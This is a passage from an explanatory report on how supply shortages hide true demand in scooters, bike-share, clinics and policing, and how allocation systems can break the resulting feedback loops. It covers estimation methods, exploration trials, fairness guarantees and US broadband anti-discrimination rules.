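An organisation may not need a record of stockouts. In the same comparison, another method that used only sales and stock levels did almost exactly as well as Kaplan–Meier, which also uses a marker for each sold-out day. But the organisation does need stock levels, which a database of completed trips or sales usually omits.

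### Where did the riders walk from?

Both corrections treat each place separately, so neither accounts for trips by riders who walked in from another neighbourhood. In Providence, Paul and colleagues used the locations of available scooters throughout the day to estimate where such riders started walking.

They divided the city into 400-metre squares and assumed that people start looking for scooters at random moments, at a rate that depends on the square and the hour. Each person has a maximum walking distance and takes the nearest scooter within it, or gives up if there is none. In the standard settings, 70 per cent of people will consider only scooters in their own square, and nobody will walk more than a kilometre. These figures come from earlier research and discussions with city planners, not from the scooter data.

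The method starts with a guess at demand in every square and repeats two steps until the estimates settle. It first shares out each trip among the squares the rider could have come from. It then adds up each square's share of trips and corrects for people who found nothing:

estimated demand = trips assigned to the square ÷ chance that a person there finds a scooter

Suppose square B always has scooters and records ten trips an hour, while neighbouring square A never has any, and 30 per cent of potential riders in A would walk to B. If the method starts from an assumption of equal demand, it attributes about 7.7 of the ten trips to riders from B and 2.3 to riders from A. Dividing 2.3 by 0.3 gives 7.7, so it estimates demand of about 7.7 trips an hour in each square. If it starts from an assumption of no demand in A, it attributes all ten trips to riders from B, and its estimate for A stays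 at zero. The records fit both answers equally well. A few days with scooters in A would help to show which is closer to the true demand.

Paul and colleagues found the same weakness in a small simulation. Two squares always had a scooter, and each produced ten trips an hour. Depending on the starting guess, the method estimated either ten riders an hour in those two squares and none elsewhere, or 4.3 riders an hour in every square.

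Availability varied much more in Providence, which made the results steadier. The researchers left out squares where the chance of finding a scooter was below 1 per cent. In the remaining squares, changing the starting guess typically made no difference to the estimate, and changed it by about two at most. In the squares they left out, the estimates could differ by as much as 103. The researchers' application for planners treats such places as having too little data, which is more useful than showing a zero.

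They also tested the method on an artificial city where they knew the true demand. Busy squares always had scooters, and the others had them on a random share of days. When that share was one in ten, the typical error in squares next to the busy ones was 0.96 riders, compared with 1.50 for the simple method of dividing trips by availability. In squares where nobody wanted to start a trip, the simple method overestimated demand by as many as four riders, because it counted people who had walked in from elsewhere. The new method's largest error there was 0.78 riders. The simple method did better in isolated squares, where there were few walkers to trace.

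The simulated riders followed the same walking rule that the method assumes, so the test could not show how the method performs if real people behave differently. In isolated squares with a true demand of two riders but no scooters, both methods missed the demand completely.

This method produced the Providence result described earlier. Between noon and 3 p.m., estimated demand was at least twice the recorded trip rate in more than half of the squares in part of the city's South region.

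### How long did the scooters wait?

The time a scooter stands unused also shows how much people want it. If every scooter is taken within minutes of arriving, demand is probably higher than the trip count. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formula. The queue is "flipped" because scooters wait for riders, instead of customers waiting for a cashier. Each rider who arrives removes one scooter from the queue.

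For places where riders outnumber arriving scooters, they derived an approximation that a planner could work out on paper:

riders per hour = scooters dropped off per hour + 1 ÷ average wait in hours

Suppose ten scooters an hour arrive in a square and each waits an average of six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, before a rider takes it. The formula gives 10 + 10, or 20 riders an hour. Riders cannot take more scooters than arrive, so the log shows only about ten trips an hour, and about half of the riders left without a scooter. If the average wait were 30 minutes, the estimate would be 12 riders an hour, and few would have left without one.

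Yang and colleagues measured the waits by pairing each drop-off with the next unpaired pickup, as if riders always took the scooter that had been there longest. They assumed that riders and scooters arrive randomly, independently and at constant rates during the hour. They also treated each square as separate, so a person who walks in from an empty square counts as local demand. A fuller version estimates both arrival rates at once, because a station with no free docks can hide drop-offs too.

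The first tests of the method used simulated data. With 100 drop-offs and 195 riders an hour, the short formula gave an average estimate of 195.1 riders. With 105 riders, it gave 109.2, while the fuller version gave 106.3. Both versions were more accurate than two existing methods, and their advantage over an older statistical model grew as the shortage worsened. With 155 riders an hour, typical errors were under 2 per cent for the new methods and 6.5 per cent for the older model. But the simulated arrivals met all the method's assumptions, and most tests used 5,000 waiting times, far more than a quiet square would produce.

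Yang and colleagues divided Berlin into 800-metre squares and used data from the scooter company Voi for weekdays in April 2021, between 5 and 6 p.m. The share of riders who found no scooter was highest in moderately popular squares away from the centre, especially those with offices and shops. They suggest that many people left work there at the same time and that Voi moved too few scooters to the suburbs.

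Demand was also more heavily censored in squares with fewer recorded trips. A feedback loop depends on this pattern, because a forecast based on trips would then underestimate the quieter squares most. However, the method may have exaggerated the pattern, because Yang and colleagues did not allow an estimate to fall below the number of recorded pickups. Random errors are large in squares with few scooters, and under this rule they could add hidden demand but not make it negative.

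The waiting times were consistent with the model in 78.1 per cent of Berlin squares. More than half of the squares that failed this test had under 100 recorded waits. Passing the test supports the model only moderately, because the test uses waiting times for scooters that somebody eventually took and leaves out riders who found none. The data also came from the positions of idle scooters, so staff moving a scooter by van could look like a trip.

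At New York's bike-share stations, shortages were worst near homes in the morning and near offices in the evening. An area can therefore have hidden demand at 8 a.m. and spare bikes at 6 p.m., and a daily total would combine the two. This pattern also suggests that commuting caused many of the shortages, since a lasting bias against certain neighbourhoods would not reverse every afternoon.

### Testing an estimate without the true figure

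Because nobody has a complete record of demand, researchers often test their models by hiding part of the data they have. In *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, Gammelli, Peled and colleagues (2020) treated 379 days of bike-share records as true demand. For days when a group of stations had run out of bikes, they reduced the recorded demand, by half in one version, and checked whether their model could recover the original figures.

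*Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) uses a similar test for four bike hubs in New York, but moves the unmet demand to neighbouring hubs to represent riders walking there.

Researchers can usefully test whether a model recovers trips they have removed from the records, because a model that cannot do this is unlikely to detect trips that people wanted to take but couldn't. But the original records already omit people who found no bikes, so a model could pass the test and still underestimate latent demand. A model could also fail because it rightly estimated demand above the recorded figure on days when some people couldn't get a bike.

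### What the records cannot show

Kaplan–Meier gave no estimate above 12 trips in the eight-day example because the station never had more than 12 bikes. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, call the largest amount ever supplied the "observable boundary". They proved that an organisation cannot learn from its records how demand is distributed above this boundary, even with infinitely many days of data.

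Whether this matters depends on how much demand the organisation wants to meet. If turning a customer away costs three times as much as leaving a bike idle, the best supply covers all demand on 75 per cent of days. Hssaine and Sinclair showed that an organisation can learn this supply level from its records only if demand stayed below the observable boundary on at least 75 per cent of days. The eight-day example just meets this condition, because estimated demand was below 12 on 75 per cent of days. If turning a customer away cost nine times as much as leaving a bike idle, the target would be 90 per cent of days, and the records would not be enough to learn the best supply.

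In Hillside, the 60 cars each served a ride every day, so demand was never visibly below the boundary. Hssaine and Sinclair give a formula for the best hedge in such cases, which is the supply that limits the worst possible loss. It needs an upper limit for the right level of supply, and the organisation has to get that limit from somewhere other than its records. With a three-to-one cost ratio and no days of spare supply, the formula is

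best hedge = ¼ × highest past supply + ¾ × upper limit

If the operator believes that Hillside could not need more than 100 cars, the answer is 90, and if it believes the limit is 200, the answer is 165. The only figure in the log is 60, and ten more years of the same data would not change it.

Assuming a standard pattern of demand doesn't solve the problem either. Elzayn and colleagues' method can estimate unmet demand when some days sell out and others don't. But if every day sells out at 60, that record would be almost certain whether average demand were 100, 140 or 400. The method could rule out an average well below 60 but couldn't distinguish among the higher ones.

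Exact trip times can help reveal hidden demand that daily totals miss. A station whose 20 bikes have all gone by 7.30 a.m. has higher morning demand than one whose 20 bikes last until 9 p.m., although both record 20 trips. The early stockout still gives little information about afternoon demand.

None of these methods counts discouraged demand. Someone who deleted the app last year does not shorten the time a scooter sits unused or add a trip on a well-stocked day. The estimates are therefore closer to how much people would ride if supply improved tomorrow than to how much they might ride after a year of good service.

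### Evidence from outside the records

App searches can show demand that never became a trip. If 30 of every 100 people who open the app in Hillside get a ride, compared with 80 of every 100 in Riverside, the difference suggests a shortage in Hillside or a price that more people there refuse to pay. Katz proposes using the gap between searches and bookings to detect hidden demand for holiday lets, but has not tested how well this works. Public search data, such as Google Trends, can show whether interest in a city is rising while bookings stay flat, but only the company's own logs can link a search to a particular neighbourhood and date. Search counts leave out people who have stopped looking and include people who were only curious.

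Surveys can reach people who have stopped looking for a service, if they ask residents and not just customers. The Health Foundation's poll found patients who had avoided contacting their general practice, and Bogotá's crime survey found victims who had not gone to the police. Survey data can also replace an assumption in a model. Paul and colleagues suggest asking scooter users how far they would walk, which would test the assumption that 70 per cent stay in their own square. To measure latent demand, it is safer to ask people about a recent time they wanted a scooter and could not find one than about how often they would ride in an ideal service, since they may overestimate their future use.

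Population data can provide an estimate that does not depend on an area's own history, as census counts did for clinics in Sierra Leone. According to Yang and colleagues' review, Wang, Miwa and Morikawa (2023) took a similar approach to dockless bikes, relating demand to nearby places such as metro stations. But researchers usually learn these relationships from recorded trips. If operators have always put more bikes near metro stations, the model may overestimate the stations' effect on demand, because the extra bikes allowed more of the demand there to be recorded. England's hospital formula deals with a similar problem by setting its supply variables to the national average. For potholes and fallen trees, repeat reports can serve as outside evidence.

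The most convincing evidence comes from natural experiments, in which supply changed for a reason unrelated to demand. Suppose an operator moves bikes to Hillside because it has to close a depot in another district, not because of a forecast. If Hillside's supply rises by 50 per cent and its trips by 40 per cent, while trips in similar districts stay the same, the supply response is about 0.8, so most of the new bikes met demand that the old log had missed. If trips rise by only 5 per cent, the old log was probably about right, although discouraged residents may need several months to notice the change.

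Sierra Leone's new allocation system provided something close to this test. It raised consumption by an estimated 32 per cent at facilities that had often run out, although the government chose where to introduce it first.

Good natural experiments are rare. Katz lists possible sources for holiday lets, including new regulations and changes to host fees, but warns that many could affect demand as well as supply. For example, if a city adds bikes and cuts fares in the same month, it can't tell which change brought in the new riders.

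### Isolating the effect of retraining

A natural experiment can show that supply affects the records. Researchers can test whether repeated forecasting makes a gap grow by running the same simulated city twice and retraining the model in only one of the runs. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study software that recommends places to eat.

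Weng and colleagues used location data from phones to reproduce the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago metropolitan areas. Whenever a simulated resident went out to eat, recommendation software suggested up to 20 places within a realistic distance that were not yet full, and the resident picked one. In the main run, which covered about three simulated years, the researchers retrained the software every week on the previous four months of visits, including those it had recommended. The control run was identical except that they trained the software only once, on real visits.

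By the last six months, between 21 and 71 per cent of the venues had no visits from simulated residents in the retrained runs, depending on the city and the algorithm. In the control runs, the range was 5 to 30 per cent. Weng and colleagues calculated retraining's share of the loss as

(share unvisited with retraining − share unvisited without) ÷ share unvisited with retraining

Retraining accounted for between 55 and 75 per cent of the loss of venues for every algorithm in every city. A figure of 60 per cent would mean, for example, that half of the venues lost all their visitors with retraining and a fifth did without it. The loss was greatest in areas that started with few visits. After allowing for that, it was slightly greater in lower-income areas.

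The usual accuracy test cannot measure the later effects of retraining, because it compares predictions with visits that people made before the software had any influence. In Boston, the most accurate algorithm left 46 per cent of venues unvisited, while one that was about 4 per cent less accurate left 21 per cent.

The study concerns recommendations, not supply. A restaurant that the software stops recommending still has its tables, so underestimating demand there doesn't leave anyone without food. A venue counted as "unvisited" hasn't necessarily closed, because the simulation's visit counts left out most of each venue's real customers. In the main runs, residents followed the software's suggestions on every trip, which probably makes the loop stronger than it would be in practice. The percentages therefore can't be applied to bikes or medicines.

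Comparing a retrained model with an unchanged one reveals a gap that grows but may miss one that stays the same. In the example where Hillside had 60 cars and Riverside had 100, both runs would keep that split, and retraining would appear to do nothing. Adding a third run that starts with 80 cars in each district can distinguish hidden demand from low demand. If residents of both districts want 100 rides, the split stays at 80 and 80, which shows that the old difference came from the starting split. If Hillside's residents want only 60, the cars gradually return to 60 and 100, because that is where people use them.

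Such a simulation cannot reveal how much latent demand exists, because the researchers have to set the amount themselves, though they can test the range of values that the other evidence allows. They also have to assume how people react to poor service. In Weng and colleagues' simulation, residents ate out equally often whatever the software suggested, so the study does not show what happens when people give up on eating out.

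### An audit procedure

An organisation can check for a loop if it has kept its forecasts, allocations and records of both availability and use. The first three steps in the table test for hidden demand. The fourth tests whether forecasts determine supply, the fifth whether supply determines the records, and the sixth whether the effect persists or builds up over repeated rounds.

| Step | Counts for a loop | Counts against a loop |
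|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare how often each area ran out | Areas with low forecasts ran out more often | Vehicles or stock stood unused in those areas |
| 2. Correct use for availability, and set aside areas that never had enough supply to allow an estimate | The gap between areas shrinks | The gap hardly changes |
| 3. Compare the estimates with searches, surveys and population data | Many people in low-forecast areas looked for the service and failed to get it, or gave up | Few people looked for it, and non-users give reasons other than poor service |
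| 4. Find out what determined supply in each round | Supply fell after the forecast fell | A contract, a fixed minimum or a manager's decision set supply whatever the forecast |
| 5. Look for a time when supply changed for an unrelated reason | Use rose with supply and stayed higher than in similar areas | The extra supply was still unused after several months |
| 6. Simulate the system with retraining, without it, and from an even starting split | The gap grows only with retraining, or the final split depends on the starting one | Every starting split leads to one that matches latent demand |

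An audit may find hidden demand in the first three steps but no feedback loop in the fourth. For example, a clinic may be short of medicine because the road floods every year, or a district may have few bikes because its contract specifies a small number. These shortages are real, but the forecast did not cause them, and a better forecasting model would not reduce them.

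## How can an allocation system break the loop, and at what cost?

An organisation can break the loop by occasionally sending an area more than its forecast justifies, or by guaranteeing every area some supply whatever the forecast. Either can waste as little as a few per cent of supply when demand turns out to be low, though a strict guarantee wastes more. There is little evidence on what minimum-service rules have achieved. In May 2026, a US court struck down the federal rule against unequal broadband access.

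Other remedies change the calculation without collecting new evidence. The urn-model correction reweights police records, population baselines give clinics a forecast that does not depend on their own history, and fairness-corrected forecasts shift predicted demand towards disadvantaged areas. But if an area has always used up its supply, planners can only find out how much more its residents would use by supplying more.

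### Sending more than the forecast justifies

Sometimes sending an area more than its usual supply to learn its demand is called exploration. Suppose a clinic gets 60 units of a medicine every month and always uses them all. In one month out of ten, the health service sends 90. If the clinic uses 60, the old supply was enough, at least for the patients who still come. If it uses 75, demand was 75. If it uses all 90, demand was at least 90, and the next trial should be larger.

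The service can waste at most 30 units, or 5 per cent of the 600 that the clinic would normally get in ten months. The actual waste is usually smaller because, unlike a driver's idle hour, unused medicine stays available and the clinic can order less next time.

The service should pick the trial month at random, rather than choosing a month when it expects the clinic to be busy. With ten such clinics, running the trials one at a time takes only 30 extra units a month. If the warehouse is short, those units may come from patients elsewhere, so it makes sense to take them first from clinics that end the month with stock left over.

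A single trial can fail if people need time to notice that the service has improved. Suppose 100 people would each collect one unit a month from a reliable clinic, but 40 of them have stopped coming. Each month the clinic is well stocked, a fifth of those still away hear that the medicine is available and return. The clinic dispenses 68 units in the first month, and a manager might conclude that demand is 68. If the service keeps sending 90, use rises to 74 in the second month, 80 in the third and almost 90 in the sixth. One well-stocked month followed by nine ordinary ones would not reveal this growth, because the eight people who came back would soon find the shelves empty again.

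In this example, a six-month trial takes 180 extra units, of which about 58 would go unused. Running one everywhere would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise is to start with a month or two and continue wherever use is still rising.

### How much a few good days can teach

Exploration does not have to be frequent. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* shows that a few fully stocked days greatly reduce a shop's worst-case loss under the Kaplan–Meier method. They can also be much cheaper than holding more stock every day. In one set of calculations, a missed sale costs four times as much as a leftover item, and the shop normally stocks 70 per cent of the highest possible demand.

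If the shop fully stocks on five days out of 100, it gets essentially the same guarantee as if it stocked 90 per cent of the highest possible demand on all 100 days. The five days raise its average stock by about 2 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for stocking at the 90 per cent level every day.

Much of this benefit disappears if the shop treats sales as demand, because the many sold-out days then outweigh the few informative ones. The clinic has the same problem if it orders from a simple average. One month at 90 and nine at 60 average 63, so a trial that revealed demand of at least 90 would raise the forecast by only three units. An organisation that explores without changing its forecasting method will pay for the extra supply but learn little from it.

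Better methods than Kaplan–Meier may exist. With 50 days of records, five of them fully stocked, a new ordering rule in the same paper has a worst-case loss about 40 per cent lower than Kaplan–Meier's. This loss is only 5.3 per cent above the lowest that any method could guarantee if all 50 days had been fully stocked.

However, these results assume that a fully stocked day has enough supply to meet the highest possible demand. An operator whose 60 cars are always busy doesn't know how high demand could go. The model also draws each day's demand from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for customers who leave after a stockout or return when supply improves.

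### Learning while allocating

A system can also explore continuously, using the result of each allocation to choose the next. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to patrols that deter crime. In its model, each location has its own crime rate and a threshold, the amount of patrolling that prevents all crime there. The police see crimes only where patrols fall below the threshold.

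The records therefore show few incidents when there are enough patrols, whereas a stockout hides demand when supply is too low. An allocation system whose forecast treated few incidents as low demand would withdraw the patrols that had been preventing them.

In the simpler version, all locations have the same threshold, and the algorithm first searches for it. Suppose there are ten locations and two full-time officers. The officers can protect between two and ten locations, depending on how much of their time each location needs. The algorithm starts by spreading their time over six. If a crime occurs at any of these, the shares were too small, so it tries fewer locations. If no crime occurs for long enough, it tries more.

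The algorithm then chooses which locations to protect using Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible crime rate for each location at random, based on the records so far, and protects the locations with the highest draws. The draws vary widely for a location with few records, so it will sometimes get a low draw and go unprotected, and the police then learn more about it. Exploration here means withholding a service, so the residents bear the risk.

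Verma and colleagues proved that the total loss from the algorithm's mistakes grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the algorithm is designed to minimise total crime, so once it has learned the rates, it protects the locations with the most crime and usually leaves the rest with nothing.

The fair-allocation method of Elzayn and colleagues assumes that demand follows a Poisson distribution and estimates the average from how often all of an area's cars are in use. If Hillside's 60 cars are all in use on half the days, average demand must be about 60. If they are all in use on 90 per cent of days, the average is about 70, and at 99 per cent it is about 80. These estimates will be wrong if real demand varies more than a Poisson distribution allows.

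Both methods also assume stable demand. The patrol model has fixed thresholds and crime rates, and Elzayn and colleagues' method treats every day as a new draw from the same distribution. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, drop this assumption. Their algorithm compares records from different periods, and if demand seems to have changed, it discards the older records and starts over. If demand changes S times in T periods, the total loss from mistakes grows roughly in proportion to √(S × T), so quadrupling the number of changes doubles the loss. They also proved that no method can do much better. Their algorithms outperformed existing ones on data about emergency-department staffing and Covid-19 testing.

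Restarting suits changes that come from outside, such as a new season or a sales promotion, but it could backfire when poor service has caused the change. If patients have abandoned a clinic, the records from before they left may be the best evidence of latent demand, and restarting would discard them.

### When good service builds demand

Chen, Ulmer and Thomas (2025), in *To Start Up a Start-Up*, model a delivery company whose service affects its later demand. They assume that requests from a neighbourhood grow when the company makes more deliveries there and may shrink when it turns customers away. This assumption has some support from a field experiment they cite, in which Craig and co-authors (2016) found that retailers ordered more from a supplier when it had filled a larger share of their past orders.

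In a simplified version with two regions, the company should provably either divide its vehicles equally or put them all in one region. Investing in both is worthwhile when the regions are similar and demand in each can grow only to a limit, even if one starts with few customers. If demand can grow without limit, it may be better to concentrate on the region that starts with more customers.

Suppose a company has one spare van, which is enough to serve all of either Riverside or Hillside well, and a well-served district gains one new customer a month for every ten it has. Riverside starts with 200 customers and Hillside with 50, so the van would bring in 20 customers in Riverside in the first month but only five in Hillside. If growth has no limit, Riverside is the better choice. If neither district can have more than 210 customers, a company looking one month ahead would still choose Riverside,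 for ten new customers instead of five, but one looking 15 months ahead would choose Hillside, which could grow from 50 customers to about 200.

The full model includes realistic daily decisions, such as which requests to accept and how to route the vans. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulation. They chose training scenarios that would steer the software towards the strategy from the two-region analysis, which they call information shaping. Changing the rewards instead did not work well, because it gave the software no effective control over how demand developed.

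In the simulations, planning for future demand increased revenue and the share of requests served, and left the company with more customers at the end. Most earlier delivery methods optimise one day at a time and miss these gains.

Planning ahead does not necessarily help neglected areas. Giving priority to some regions sometimes earned more than treating all regions equally, and it left demand very unbalanced. Focusing on conveniently located regions was also usually better. A company that fully understands the feedback loop may choose to widen the gap because concentrating its vehicles can earn more. A public service with a duty to everyone would need to build that duty into the software's objective.

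### Guaranteeing part of the supply

A guaranteed minimum for each area can close a gap in service even if nobody studies the results. For example, the ride-hailing operator whose 160 cars settled at 100 in Riverside and 60 in Hillside could divide half of the fleet equally and allocate the other half in proportion to recorded rides. Riverside's cars would fall from 100 to 90 and then 85, while Hillside's would rise from 60 to 70 and then 75. If residents of each district want 100 rides, every car stays busy, so the guarantee does not reduce the total number of rides.

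If Hillside's residents really want only 60 rides, the split settles at about 87 cars for Riverside and 73 for Hillside. Thirteen cars then sit idle in Hillside while 13 people in Riverside go without a ride. The table shows the same calculation for other guarantees.

| Share of fleet divided equally | Gap in cars after ten reallocations, if both districts want 100 rides | Idle cars in the long run, if Hillside wants only 60 |
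|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 14 | 3 |
| 25% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | Less than 1 | 13 |
| All | 0 | 20 |

A small guarantee removes most of the gap at little cost, as long as the operator can wait.

Dividing part of the supply equally can also prevent a gap from growing when residents give up on a service. In the same simple model, with a supply response (e) of 1.2, a gap between equal districts grows under a purely proportional rule but closes if the operator divides more than a sixth of the supply equally. In general, the equal share must exceed 1 − 1/e for the gap to close.

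A fixed minimum is weaker. Guaranteeing each district at least 30 cars would not add any to Hillside, which already has 60, but it would stop a steep decline from reaching zero.

### The price of fairness

The cost of a guarantee depends on how demand varies. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, analyse an organisation that has to divide a fixed supply among areas before it knows the day's demand. They call the allocation fair if people who need the service have the same chance of getting it in every area. In an area with supply v and demand C, that chance is

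chance of service = average of the smaller of C and v ÷ average of C

An allocation is α-fair if the chances in any two areas differ by no more than α. With α = 0.1, for example, chances of 70 and 80 per cent would be close enough. The price of fairness compares the number of people that the organisation could serve with and without this condition:

price of fairness = most people served by any allocation ÷ most people served by an α-fair allocation

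The best fair allocation serves as many people as the best allocation without a fairness constraint when the price of fairness is 1, and 20 per cent fewer when it is 1.25.

In their example, a committee has two generators for two villages, and each generator can power one house. Each week, storms have a 40 per cent chance of cutting off two houses in village A and a 70 per cent chance of cutting off three in village B.

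| Generators in A and B | Average houses served per week | Chance of service in A | Chance of service in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

The committee helps the most houses by putting both generators in B, but then nobody in A ever gets one. If it insists that the chances of getting one differ by no more than 20 percentage points between the villages, it has to put one generator in each, and the price of fairness is 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27.

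An allocation system could do better by moving a generator between A and B from week to week. If one generator always stays in B and the other spends four weeks out of five in A, everyone has exactly the same chance of being served, 40 per cent. The generators then serve an average of 1.16 houses a week, which lowers the price to 1.21.

Donahue and Kleinberg proved that when an organisation can divide supply in this fractional way, meeting the fairness condition never reduces the maximum number of people it can serve by more than a factor of 1/α, whatever the pattern of demand. With α = 0.2, the limit is a factor of 5. This is because the organisation can take the allocation that serves the most people and cut every area back until it serves a fifth as many. Everyone's chance of being served is then between zero and 20 per cent, so the allocation meets the condition and still serves a fifth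 of the original number. The organisation can use the supply it has saved to serve more people.

The price of fairness is usually far below its upper limit. For the two villages, it is only 1.14 when α = 0.2. But there is no upper limit if the organisation requires exactly equal chances or can allocate only whole units.

For some patterns of demand, an organisation can allocate fairly without serving fewer people. One is the exponential distribution, which has many quiet days and a few very busy ones. Suppose demand follows this pattern, with an average of 100 in Riverside and 50 in Hillside, and the organisation has 150 units. Giving 100 units to Riverside and 50 to Hillside serves the most people on average, and people in both districts have a 63 per cent chance of service. At that split, an extra unit is equally likely to be used in either district, so moving one would not increase the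 number of people served. Under a power-law distribution, which produces extreme days more often, fairness can reduce the number of people served, but for a given number of areas the loss stays below a fixed limit.

The definition of a fair chance also matters. Suppose a clinic has three units a day and sees one patient on Monday and nine on Tuesday. It serves everyone on Monday and a third of patients on Tuesday, an average of 67 per cent. But only four of the ten patients get a unit, so a patient's chance is 40 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues average over days, while Donahue and Kleinberg count patients, which better reflects what patients experience, since most of them come on the crowded day.

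These calculations assume that the organisation knows the pattern of demand. If it relies on censored records, an allocation can satisfy a fairness rule and still leave an area short. A split of 100 cars in Riverside and 60 in Hillside looks perfectly fair in the log, because everyone whose demand was recorded got a ride. The operator has to estimate latent demand before applying the rule. Donahue and Kleinberg also point out that their definition does not account for past differences in resources, which another definition of fairness might try to correct.

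### Minimum-service rules in practice

Providence sets a minimum share of scooter trips for each region, but an operator controls only where it puts its scooters, and people may not ride them. A rule about availability, such as requiring a scooter within 400 metres of most homes for 80 per cent of the day, would be easier to enforce fairly. It would also create the well-stocked periods that planners need to estimate demand. Little is known about whether either kind of rule has increased ridership in neglected areas.

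US broadband law comes closer to a general ban on unequal service. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to adopt rules against discrimination in broadband access based on income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. The law is meant to let people within a provider's service area subscribe to comparable service on comparable terms, as far as this is technically and economically feasible. The goal is equal treatment rather than a minimum level of service, and it does not cover areas outside the provider's network.

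The FCC's 2023 rule banned both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, meaning neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group. The ban on disparate impact could have covered a feedback loop. A company that upgrades its network where it expects the most subscribers may unintentionally neglect poorer areas, and slow service may then keep subscriptions there low. The company could have defended its policy by proving genuine technical or economic constraints. A low forecast might have helped it do so, even if past neglect had lowered the forecast.

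On 6 May 2026, the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court held that Congress had not authorised the FCC to penalise disparate impact. It compared the broadband law with employment laws that forbid practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and found no similar wording about effects. It also held that the rule covered too many kinds of business besides broadband providers.

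The FCC still has a legal duty to adopt a rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026) explains that no federal rules currently put this part of the law into effect, and that the court's reasoning limits any new ones to intentional discrimination. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, voted against the 2023 rule and welcomed the decision. Panellists quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FCC’s Digital Discrimination Rules Poised for a Narrower Rewrite* (2026) expected a much narrower replacement. A rule limited to intentional discrimination would not cover a company that had mistaken poor service for low demand in its forecasts.

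This matters because intent may be a small part of the problem. When the FCC adopted the 2023 rule, it said it had found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination was limiting broadband access.

Public money can increase supply without a finding of discrimination. The same law provided $42.45 billion in grants for planning and building broadband networks. President Trump cancelled a separate programme of digital equity grants in 2025. Route Fifty's *Judge reinstates digital equity grants* (2026) reports that a federal judge restored the programme but agreed that using race as a determining factor in awards was illegal. A programme that chose areas by their measured lack of service would avoid that objection.

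### When low demand is real

If Hillside's residents want only 60 rides, the 13 idle cars are wasted. A city with many quiet districts could waste a large part of its fleet by guaranteeing all of them generous service.

The operator can discover that it has sent Hillside too many cars more easily than that it has sent too few, because idle cars show up in its records the next day, while missing riders may never appear there. It can therefore start with a generous guarantee and reduce it if cars are still idle after several months, by which time discouraged residents should have had a chance to return.

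A trial can be worthwhile even when hidden demand is unlikely. Suppose the health service has spare stock, and using a unit does as much good as wasting one does harm. If the clinic's trial succeeds, its patients get an extra 30 units a month for ten months, starting with the trial month, or 300 in total. If it fails, the service wastes 30 units. The trial is therefore worth running if its chance of success is better than one in 11. If the stock would otherwise go to patients at another clinic, moving it may bring no overall gain, and the case for doing so depends on fairness.

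An organisation can also reduce waste by choosing where to run trials. If scooters stand unused in an area for most of the day, adding more is unlikely to reveal anything. Trials are more useful where supply often runs out. Even there, the organisation should first check that people can use what arrives, since a clinic may be closed, as some were in Sierra Leone.

A service that few people use may still be worth keeping. A village clinic may treat only a few patients a month, but those patients may have no other clinic within reach. If many more people need treatment but don't seek it, extra stock alone won't help much, and the health service may do better to spend the money on home visits or transport.
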